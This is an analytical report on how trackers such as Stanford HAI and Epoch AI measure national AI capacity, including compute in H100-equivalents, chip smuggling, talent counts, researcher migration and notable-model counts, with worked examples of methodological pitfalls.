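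The AI Index counts projects on GitHub but not on domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode, which Chinese developers also use. Stanford HAI accepts that it probably understates China's share for this reason. Better methods of locating GitHub users would not fix this. The ratio of 2.9 American projects to every Chinese one is therefore best read as a comparison of the two countries' presence on GitHub, an American website.

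Country data are also incomplete for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Stanford HAI's download figures cover the 200 most popular models each week, which account for about half of all downloads. American developers' share of downloads has fallen in recent years, but much of that share has gone to users with no stated affiliation, some of whom may well be American.

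## Measuring a country's computing power

The number of data centres in a country can misrepresent its computing power because the count ignores their size. A small building that hosts local firms' websites counts the same as a campus with several hundred thousand AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, the United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449, but few people who follow AI would rank Germany second in computing power.

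The Chinese figure looks low even as a count of buildings. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) puts the number of large data centres alone at 633 in 2023. Stanford HAI's figures come from Cloudscene, a commercial source that may cover Chinese sites less completely.

Public supercomputers are easier to document than those of private companies, which have much larger machines and rarely publish a full inventory. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records that Japan's ABCI 3.0 opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. The paper also points out that a machine's place in a published ranking of supercomputers doesn't show that it suits AI training or that outsiders can use it.

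Another option is to count cloud regions, the groups of nearby data centres through which companies such as Amazon rent out computing. Providers list their regions publicly, but a region may have few AI chips or none. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore looked for regions that offer graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. According to *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), their census found a "Compute North" of a few countries with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful hardware. These groups indicate what a local customer can rent, but not how many chips each country has.

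### A common unit for different chips

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents, because a simple count would give an old chip as much weight as a new one that is several times faster. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. If the Norwegian data centre that the imaging firm uses has 1,000 H100s and 1,000 TPUv7s, it has 2,000 chips but 1,000 + (2.3 × 1,000) = 3,300 H100-equivalents.

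Converting chip counts into computing power also changes the measured growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Using fewer digits reduces precision but allows more speed, and the choice of format can change a country's total. An earlier Epoch AI count used 16-bit operations. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion of these per second and twice as many 8-bit ones. A chip that performs 500 trillion per second in either format counts as about half an H100 by the 16-bit rule and about a quarter by the 8-bit rule. Switching to the 8-bit rule would therefore halve the measured computing power of a country that relied on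 such chips.

Official targets can be even harder to convert. Hanso reports that China aimed for 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025, measured in 32-bit operations (one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the target is equivalent to about 4.5 million H100s. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed by mistake would give about 150,000. Neither number is a good estimate of how many AI chips China has, because the national total also includes ordinary servers.

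Even a correct conversion to H100-equivalents measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, although it has more and faster memory than the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, cautions that operations per second are an incomplete measure.

### From company accounts to a world total

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many have been sold. It divides the makers' reported revenue by average chip prices, which it estimates from press and analyst reports. If Nvidia earned $30 billion from a chip at an average price of $30,000, it sold a million of them. An average price of $35,000 would reduce that figure to about 857,000.

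Stanford HAI uses these estimates to put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists the makers covered as Amazon, AMD, Google, Huawei and Nvidia. The data for Nvidia and Google start in 2022, and those for the other three in 2024. Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors, such as Cambricon, aren't on the list, so the total omits some of the chips that China makes for itself.

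The total of 17.1 million is probably too low. In Stanford HAI's chart, it grows by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, during a building boom, so the fourth-quarter sales data were probably incomplete when Stanford HAI took them. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 20 million for the same date. Epoch AI's figures have also contained errors. In April 2026 it removed around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the total in its ownership data, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category.

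Sales figures also include chips that aren't running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be running for weeks or months. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 made up almost a quarter of all the computing power sold up to then, so if installation takes three months, that share wasn't yet running. Old chips distort the total less, because those sold before 2024 account for only 9% of the 17.1 million.

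Assigning the chips to owners takes more judgement. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each company's share. Epoch AI then adjusts these shares. For example, it raised Meta's 2025 share from about 11% to 13% because, at 11%, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure during an AI boom. It also allows for discounts. If buyers with a share *h* of the market pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. With half the market and a 10% discount, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 6% more.

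The method performs well when a company publishes enough data to check it. CoreWeave disclosed 850 megawatts of working capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the company's installed fleet at about 781,000 H100-equivalents, based on the power each type of chip needs. Applying the ratio of computing to power at a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, gives 734,000, which is 6% lower. The fleet estimate also implies $4.93 billion of revenue for the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

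### Shares by country

Two different sources give similar figures for the American and Chinese shares of AI computing power. The first is Epoch AI's list of 786 large clusters, which are groups of chips connected to work together. *Compute Power by Geography* uses the 482 with a confirmed location and performance, and gives the United States 77.6% of their 16-bit capacity and China 10.8%. The second is customs records combined with estimates of domestic production. Using these, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

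Both sources put America about 7 to 1 ahead. This agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the sources cover different periods, use different units and have different gaps. The cluster list depends on what companies and governments reveal. The Federal Reserve (2026), America's central bank, treats the list's Chinese entries as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Customs records don't depend on these disclosures, but they miss chips that cross a border under a false description.

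The shares correct the data-centre ranking by reducing the American lead over China, which was 12 to 1, and by removing Germany and Britain from second and third place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan in AI supercomputing as marginal.

Comparing the largest sites gives a wider gap than comparing national totals. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. This ratio of 14 to 1 is twice the ratio between the national totals. It shows who can put the most chips in one place, but a country can have a lot of computing power without a giant site.

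Epoch AI's staff estimated the Horinger figure partly from satellite images, which they used to judge when each building was finished. They looked for blurred cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars as signs that a building was operating, and combined this evidence with company statements and a model of the cooling equipment. For at least some of the buildings, they also multiplied the stated capacity by 76%, the reported share of rack space in use in the surrounding district, so an error in that percentage would carry over to the estimate. The figure will also become outdated quickly, as the site had only 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025.

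Electrical capacity is easier to find than chip counts, but it overstates the computing power of countries with less efficient chips. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, 29% of the 590 megawatts Abilene had in March 2026. Measured in H100-equivalents, Horinger is 16% of Abilene's size, because it gets about 480 from each megawatt and Abilene gets about 860.

World totals for power are also rough. Stanford HAI puts AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to New York state's peak demand. It multiplies the chips' rated power of 11.8 gigawatts by about 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other uses. Epoch AI elsewhere describes the full draw as roughly twice the chips' rating, which would give under 24 gigawatts, a difference nearly as large as New Zealand's peak demand.

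### Located, owned, used and designed

The customs shares describe where chips are. A country's companies may own chips abroad, rent them from foreigners or depend on foreign designs, and counting each of these gives a different national total. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find the same problem across the whole industry. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions in their map of the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but Vietnam hosts four.

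The table gives approximate shares of the world's AI computing power for the two largest holders. The ownership and design rows are estimates for the end of 2025, based on a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Basis | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Located in the country | 72% | 10% |
| Owned by its companies | At least 78% | 6%, or 9% with smuggled chips |
| Used by its companies | Unknown | Unknown |
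| Designed by its companies | 96% | 4% |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71%, according to Epoch AI, and adding xAI and CoreWeave brings the American ownership figure to 78%. That is higher than the share located in the United States, which is consistent with American cloud companies often building abroad. The two shares cover different periods, though, because the location data also include most of 2026.

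Estimating China's computing power takes more steps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which it puts at about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million from legal and domestic sources, or 6% of the world total. Legal purchases from Nvidia account for about 400,000, so most of the other 800,000 must be Huawei's.

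China's 4% share, counted by where chips are designed, isn't likely to rise soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of fast memory is a large part of the reason, but more memory would not close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. America's 96% share depends on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Counting chips by where they are made would credit the great majority of computing power to Taiwan.

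Use is the hardest row to fill, because the company that trains a model often doesn't own the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. SpaceX's AI division owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Such an arrangement doesn't change national totals when both companies are American.

The choice between counting chips by owner, location or user matters a great deal when the parties are in different countries. If a Singaporean cloud company installs 50,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and rents all of them to a Chinese internet company, the chips count towards Singapore's total by owner, Malaysia's by location and China's by user.

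| Question | Country credited with 50,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Malaysia |
| Whose company owns them? | Singapore |
| Whose company uses them? | China |
| Whose company designed them? | United States |

The Chinese company gains computing power equal to more than half of Horinger's, but China's totals by location and ownership don't change. Malaysia's total rises by 50,000 chips, although no Malaysian researcher can use them while the contract lasts. Someone estimating how many models Chinese companies can train should count the chips by user. None of the four answers is enough to determine political control, because Malaysia could cut the power, Singapore could regulate the owner and the United States could stop supplying replacements. Similarly, Liu and Turobov don't accept location or headquarters as proof of government control.

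The example is invented, but companies do rent computing power this way. Oracle's AI cloud customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and American export rules still allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. How much they rent is unclear. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for anyone to rent. Most of the renters are surely not Chinese, but if Chinese companies rented even 5% of that capacity, they would have another 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the Nvidia computing power that China had bought legally.

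Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) begins to fill this gap by estimating how much computing power five leading developers use. It lists companies, so it can't yet supply the missing row.

### Smuggled and undisclosed chips

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the figures for China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding these to the 1.2 million from legal and domestic sources gives China between 1.5 million and 2.8 million, or 7% to 14% of the world total. The world total doesn't change, because Nvidia had already recorded the sales, so smuggling affects only which country the chips are counted under.

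Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. This estimate counts chips, while Epoch AI's higher median is in H100-equivalents. The two would agree if the average smuggled chip was about one and a half times as fast as an H100.

Chips that reach a country through another one are hard to place. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap doesn't prove smuggling, because trade partners' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. If the servers were smuggled, a count based on Malaysia's recorded imports and exports would wrongly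 place them in Malaysia.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace other routes for restricted chips into China. Some probably arrived through university purchases. The report also examines who is behind a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. If the ownership of such a large importer is unclear, a table of chips by the owner's nationality will contain some guesses.

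Chips can also be hard to assign to a country even when their location is known. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into the mainland. They equal 600,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly a third of the median estimate for all of mainland China at the end of 2025. A tracker that combines Hong Kong with the mainland would greatly increase China's total by counting them. If it listed Hong Kong separately, Hong Kong would look like a major AI power, even though the chips are in storage.

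### Idle chips, training and everyday use

Capacity figures count every chip as if it were running at its peak speed, even one still in its box. Real use is lower, and companies seldom disclose it. Even for CoreWeave, whose whole business is renting out chips, Epoch AI had to assume 80% utilisation when it checked the company's revenue. If one country has 100,000 H100-equivalents in use 40% of the time and another has 60,000 in use 80% of the time, the second gets more computing done.

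Software affects how much of a chip's peak speed a developer can reach. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. One H100-equivalent of Huawei chips therefore probably provides somewhat less usable computing power than an actual H100, though nobody has a reliable figure for the difference.

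Training a large model and serving it to users (inference) place different demands on hardware. Training needs many closely connected chips, so the size of the largest site matters. Inference can be spread across many smaller sites, but its speed often depends more on memory and communication between chips than on arithmetic. Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 for this reason. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country that bought mostly the newest chips would rank higher in inference capacity than in H100-equivalents.

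National totals combine both uses with much else. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. It estimates OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by converting the electrical capacity the company disclosed into the mix of Nvidia chips on sale each year. That is less than a tenth of the world total but close to the median estimate of 1.9 million for all of mainland China, including smuggled chips. China's total capacity is a poor guide to what any one Chinese laboratory can use, because several laboratories share it with each other and with the rest of the economy.

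### How objective the figures are

Supporters of compute as a measure call it the most objective sign of national AI capacity, and they have a reasonable case. Identifying an H100 as an AI chip doesn't require a keyword list. A handful of companies make nearly all the chips, and most of them publish audited accounts. The remaining uncertainty is also modest for this field. The highest estimate of China's chips at the end of 2025 is about twice the lowest, whereas four methods of finding AI patents gave totals that differed by a factor of nine.

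However, only the unit of computing power is mostly objective. Operations per second are a physical quantity, though counting 8-bit operations is a convention. Splitting Nvidia's revenue among its customers depends on analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's adjustments, and assigning a rented chip to a country is as much a choice as assigning a patent or a funding round. There are no national totals for computing power by who uses it, which is arguably the most relevant basis for judging who can train models.

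The United States still leads China when all of this is taken into account. Suppose the highest smuggling estimate is right, so that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and that Chinese companies rent another million from data centres in the United States. If 72% of the world's 20 million were in the United States, counting the rented capacity as China's would reduce the American total from 14.4 million to 13.4 million and raise China's to 3.8 million. The United States would still have 3.5 times as much.

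The ranking below these two countries is far less certain. Epoch AI can't fully break down who owns roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips, or around 3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than even the highest estimate for China. Some of it is in government-backed projects to build national AI capacity, which brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia says the main customers for these projects are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Any of these five countries could plausibly rank third by ownership.

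## Measuring a country's AI talent

Trackers have to infer who works on AI from what people publish, the skills they list, the degrees they hold or the jobs that employers advertise. These methods produce very different totals. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. The job data in its chapter on the economy imply that American employers sought AI skills in about 990,000 advertised vacancies that year. The Economist examined 483 people who contributed to GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, and even that small group included marketing and design staff.

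| What trackers count | Data source | Threshold | Poorly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at top conferences | Papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | One accepted paper | Countries whose companies keep research private, above all the United States |
| AI authors and inventors | Public research and career records collected by the firm Zeki | A record of contributing to research, datasets or models | China, and all other countries outside a group of 21 |
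| People with AI skills | LinkedIn profiles | Two AI engineering skills, or any past or present AI job | Mainland China, and countries where few people use LinkedIn |
| Vacancies | Online advertisements collected by Lightcast | One AI skill in the text | Mainland China, and countries where employers seldom advertise online |
| Graduates | University records | A degree in a chosen subject | Countries that recruit experts trained abroad |
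| Staff of leading laboratories | Credits on papers and models | A name on the list | Countries whose laboratories don't publish names |

LinkedIn's count of AI talent relies partly on the skills members choose to list, and it includes anyone who has ever worked as a data scientist. By this count, AI talent makes up 2.1% of members in Israel, 1.0% in India and 0.88% in the United States, according to Stanford HAI. India's share is probably higher than that of the United States because Indians with LinkedIn profiles are a small and unusually educated part of the population. AI specialists are far more common among them than among Indians in general.

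Job advertisements measure demand for workers. In Singapore, 4.7% of them list AI skills, compared with 2.6% in the United States. A country with too few AI specialists could score higher on this measure than one with plenty, because its employers would have to keep advertising.

Graduate numbers show how many people a country trains, whether or not they stay. No standard list of AI degrees exists, so comparisons often use science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a whole. The Economist reports that about two-fifths of Chinese university students take these subjects, roughly double the American share. That figure includes students of civil engineering and geology, so it measures potential recruits to AI more than it measures AI talent.

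### A world count without China

Stanford HAI relies on Zeki's data when it says that the United States is "home to more AI talent than any other country". The table gives the five largest totals and the two highest rates per person. The rate for India and the numbers of PhD holders are calculated from the published figures.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | PhD holders among them |
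|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | 92,600 |
| India | 50,460 | 3.5 | 9,300 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58.1 | 12,500 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 49.6 | 17,600 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76.2 | 11,500 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | 4,400 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | 2,400 |

Zeki looks only for talent outside China, so its dataset has no row for China and can't support Stanford HAI's statement as worded. It does support the narrower claim that the United States has more than four times as many AI authors and inventors as any of the other 20 countries in the dataset.

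With 1.4 billion people, China would pass the American total at about 16 AI authors and inventors per 100,000, a lower rate than Italy's 22.4. At India's rate, China would have only about 49,000, and the statement would be true. But Chinese institutions publish far more AI papers than Indian or American ones, so a rate close to India's is hard to believe. The statement is unproven and quite possibly wrong.

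The United States ranks eighth by rate among the countries that Stanford HAI charts. In small countries, though, the rate can depend on a single employer. A company that opened a laboratory with 500 qualifying researchers would add about 8 per 100,000 to Singapore's rate and about 0.15 to America's. The United States has 33 times as many of these people in total as Singapore.

Raising the threshold to a PhD also changes the ranking. Britain rises from fourth to second and India drops from second to fifth. Zeki's threshold is meant to exclude people who merely apply existing technology, but requiring a PhD wouldn't reliably exclude them either.

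Out-of-date profiles are another source of error. Stanford HAI explains that when someone's career record stops, Zeki carries their last known location forward to the present. A researcher who left California for Shenzhen in 2023 without updating their profile could still count towards the American total in 2025.

### Counts that include China

The best-known talent count that covers China is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It compares authors at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022 by where they took their first degree, did graduate study and worked. The conference accepted 21.6% of submitted papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, so MacroPolo treated these authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. That is a loose inference, because an acceptance rate describes only submitted papers. The count excludes even excellent researchers if their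 employers don't let them publish.

The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors in total. The workplace figures below for earlier years come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
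|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | – | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |

China's five-point lead by workplace in 2025 is less certain than a sample of 4,000 authors suggests, because co-authors often work at the same institution. The margin of error on the lead would be about 2.6 points if all 4,000 were independent, but about 6.6 points, enough to erase the lead, if each paper's authors all worked in the same country. The lead has some support from Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), who analysed every paper accepted in 2024 and 2025 and also found that China had become the largest contributor.

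The number of these researchers at American institutions can rise even as their share falls, because the conference has grown. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and, according to KrASIA, 5,290 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number working in the United States roughly doubled while their share fell from 59% to 32%, and the number in China grew about twelvefold. Qualifying as "top" talent also became easier, since the conference accepted nearly four times as many papers.

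The Economist gives two reasons why NeurIPS papers may overstate China's AI talent. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. It still suggests that if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028. China's share grew by 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 but by only nine in the next three years, so the forecast depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the trend.

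Digital Science, a research data company, draws on a much wider range of publications. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) presents a study by the company's chief executive, Daniel Hook, using its Dimensions database. The Economist cites the company's finding that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, though fewer per person.

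That finding contradicts Stanford HAI's claim about American talent, but the two counts use different rules. Digital Science must define AI fairly narrowly, because it found 60,000 AI publications in 2024, according to UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, while Stanford HAI found about 258,000 papers. Digital Science also counts students, who make up 47% of China's AI researchers and about 30% of those in the West. Without students, China would still be ahead of the three Western regions combined only if its full total were at least 32% larger than theirs (0.70 ÷ 0.53 = 1.32). It would probably still be ahead of the United States alone.

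### One researcher, up to four countries

Assigning researchers to countries is harder than assigning papers, because people move. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the career of Yang Zhilin, who earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in 2015 and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States. In 2023 he returned to China to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The invented imaging firm, unlike Yang's career, shows the difference between an employer's location and its nationality. Suppose the firm, which is registered in Delaware, has an engineer who was born in India, took a first degree in Britain and now works in Toronto.

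| Attribution rule | Yang as a doctoral student | Yang since 2023 | The imaging firm's engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | China | China | India |
| Country of first degree | China | China | United Kingdom |
| Employer's location | United States | China | Canada |
| Employer's nationality | United States | China | United States |

Trackers rarely have data on where people were born. MacroPolo uses the country of their first degree instead, so a student from Shanghai who enrols at Berkeley at 18 counts as American. In an earlier study of NeurIPS 2018, MacroPolo (2019) also used high schools and acknowledged that both were imperfect proxies.

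Stanford HAI's report uses different rules to assign talent and papers to countries. Zeki's talent data use the location of the job, while the list of the 100 most-cited papers uses the headquarters of the author's organisation. A researcher in an American company's Zurich office would count as Swiss in the talent data and as American in the list of papers. Switzerland's and Singapore's high rates would fall if the talent data counted people working for foreign companies towards the company's home country, though it is unclear by how much.

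In 2019, which country led in AI talent depended on whether researchers were counted by where they earned their first degree or where they worked. China was ahead of the United States by first degree, with 29% of NeurIPS authors to America's 20%, but far behind by workplace, with 11% to 59%. By 2025 China led on both measures, by about four to one on first degrees and less than 1.2 to one on workplaces. There is no comparable series by employer's nationality. China's 2025 workplace lead would narrow if American companies' laboratories in China were credited to the United States, and widen if Chinese companies' American offices were credited to China.

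Counting talent by origin and counting it by workplace give such different results because American institutions employ many Chinese graduates. In 2019, 27% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in China. The share was 38% in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, and about 35% in 2025. These researchers count as Chinese talent by origin and American talent by workplace, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

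### The 89% fall in moves to the United States

According to Stanford HAI, moves to the United States by AI researchers and developers have fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. However, the report's mobility chart shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so a decline could reflect more departures as well as fewer arrivals. American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025.

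Net flow can fall by 89% without any change in arrivals. If 1,000 people arrive each year and departures rise from 760 one year to 974 the next, the net gain falls from 240 to 26. If the 89% refers to the charted series, it could reflect fewer arrivals, more departures or both, and each would call for a different government response.

The numbers of people are also small. The chart's 2025 values are all multiples of one-twelfth, which fits Zeki's practice of averaging monthly moves over a year. So a value of 26.0 means a net gain of 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 at the peak. Even the peak was less than 2% of the 220,520 authors and inventors now in the United States.

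The chart probably counts only moves among its 21 countries, which leaves out most of the world. Those countries' gains and losses in 2025 add up to a net total of about four people, and they would nearly cancel like this if each country's gain were another's loss. If the chart does count only those moves, it excludes researchers who moved from China, which is not one of the 21 and is the largest foreign source of top AI researchers at American institutions.

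Late updates to profiles could account for some of the fall in the last year. Zeki's method counts people who moved in 2025 but haven't yet changed their profiles as still living in the old country, which would shrink both gains and losses. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the chapter, describes India's large net losses as rebounding near the end of the series. Either late updates or a real slowdown in Indian migration to the United States would produce this pattern, so only later editions can show how much of the fall was real.

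Top researchers had become less mobile by 2022, when MacroPolo found that 42% worked outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

Sheehan and Zhuang studied the group that is probably missing from Stanford HAI's chart. MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 who had earned their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were in other countries. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% would be hard to reconcile with a mass departure of established researchers.

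The follow-up couldn't detect people who never went to the United States, and their number seems to be growing. The Economist found that the share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who had remained in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. It also found that the share of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

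A return rate of 28% is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's 10%. The Economist's 28% covers graduates of universities in any foreign country, including people who finished their degrees after 2019 and had not yet settled anywhere. It also covers only people who still publish at NeurIPS. This probably overstates the return rate, because researchers who join secretive American laboratories drop out of the sample, while those who become professors in China have strong reasons to keep submitting papers.

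### Headcount and the people who lead projects

Yang's move to China reduced the American headcount by one. Moonshot has since raised more than $1 billion, and its models are among the best available for download. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. The headcount would have fallen by the same amount if any other ten people on the list had left.

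Trackers can respond by raising the threshold, which may change the result. In the 2018 study, Chinese institutions employed 33% of the Chinese-born researchers in MacroPolo's upper tier, but a much smaller share of those in its elite tier. In 2022, far more of the top 2% still worked in the United States than in any other country, although the US lead in the top 20% had shrunk. However, MacroPolo ranks people by their conference papers, and the people who decide how to train a leading model may publish very little.

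Staff lists from laboratories come closer to identifying these people, but estimates of how much American laboratories rely on Chinese talent vary with the list used. The Economist found that 15% of GPT-5's contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China. The GPT-5 list includes staff who don't do research, which lowers the percentage, while the Meta list covers a small group of recent recruits.

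DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised its American rivals in January 2025, relied mostly on people trained in China. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for education or work. Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree. The two findings are consistent because core contributors are a smaller group and experience abroad can mean a job or a research visit.

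This evidence shows that a company can build a leading model with a largely domestic team, but it doesn't show which team members were indispensable. A list of authors doesn't distinguish the person who devised the training method from someone who prepared the test data. Identifying the leaders requires knowing who made the main decisions, and few laboratories publish that information.

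## Whether compute or talent better tracks the ability to build leading models

Compute and researchers are both inputs, so deciding which better indicates a country's ability to build leading models requires an outcome to compare them with. People commonly use three: the number of notable models a country releases, the quality of its best model, and how many months that model trails the world leader. These measures can rank countries differently, since a country with one excellent model could lead on quality but rank below a country with twenty decent models on the number released.

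### Counting notable models

Using Epoch AI's list, Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a record result on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for AI models), historical importance or a high training cost. Staff can also add models they judge equally important.

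A model counts as high-cost if training it cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model cost $200 million to train, the threshold would be $2 million. This criterion biases comparisons of compute and talent toward compute, because a laboratory can get a mediocre model onto the list by spending enough on computing, while hiring excellent researchers doesn't qualify a model by itself.

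The list is incomplete. Epoch AI has recorded notability criteria for 1,128 of the 3,731 models in its database. It usually adds famous releases within days, but others can take months, so Stanford HAI's snapshot of 12 February 2026 may miss some recent models. Chinese models have historically been less likely to qualify as notable, so Epoch AI used its wider database to study Chinese trends in compute. The citation threshold is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's documentation gives it as 5,000 and its FAQ gives it as 1,000.

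Adding models to a database late can create false trends. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China's model count doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025. But Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025, so its revised Chinese figure for 2024 must be above 30. The 15 probably comes from the previous edition of the AI Index, before Epoch AI had added many of China's 2024 models.

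Stanford HAI assigns a model to the country of each institution its paper's authors belong to, so one model can count for several countries. Epoch AI lists models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI counts 12 notable models from Google in 2025, including DeepMind's, but only one from Britain. If half of the 12 also counted as British, Britain would overtake South Korea for third place. South Korea's position depends largely on LG, whose research arm made four notable models that year.

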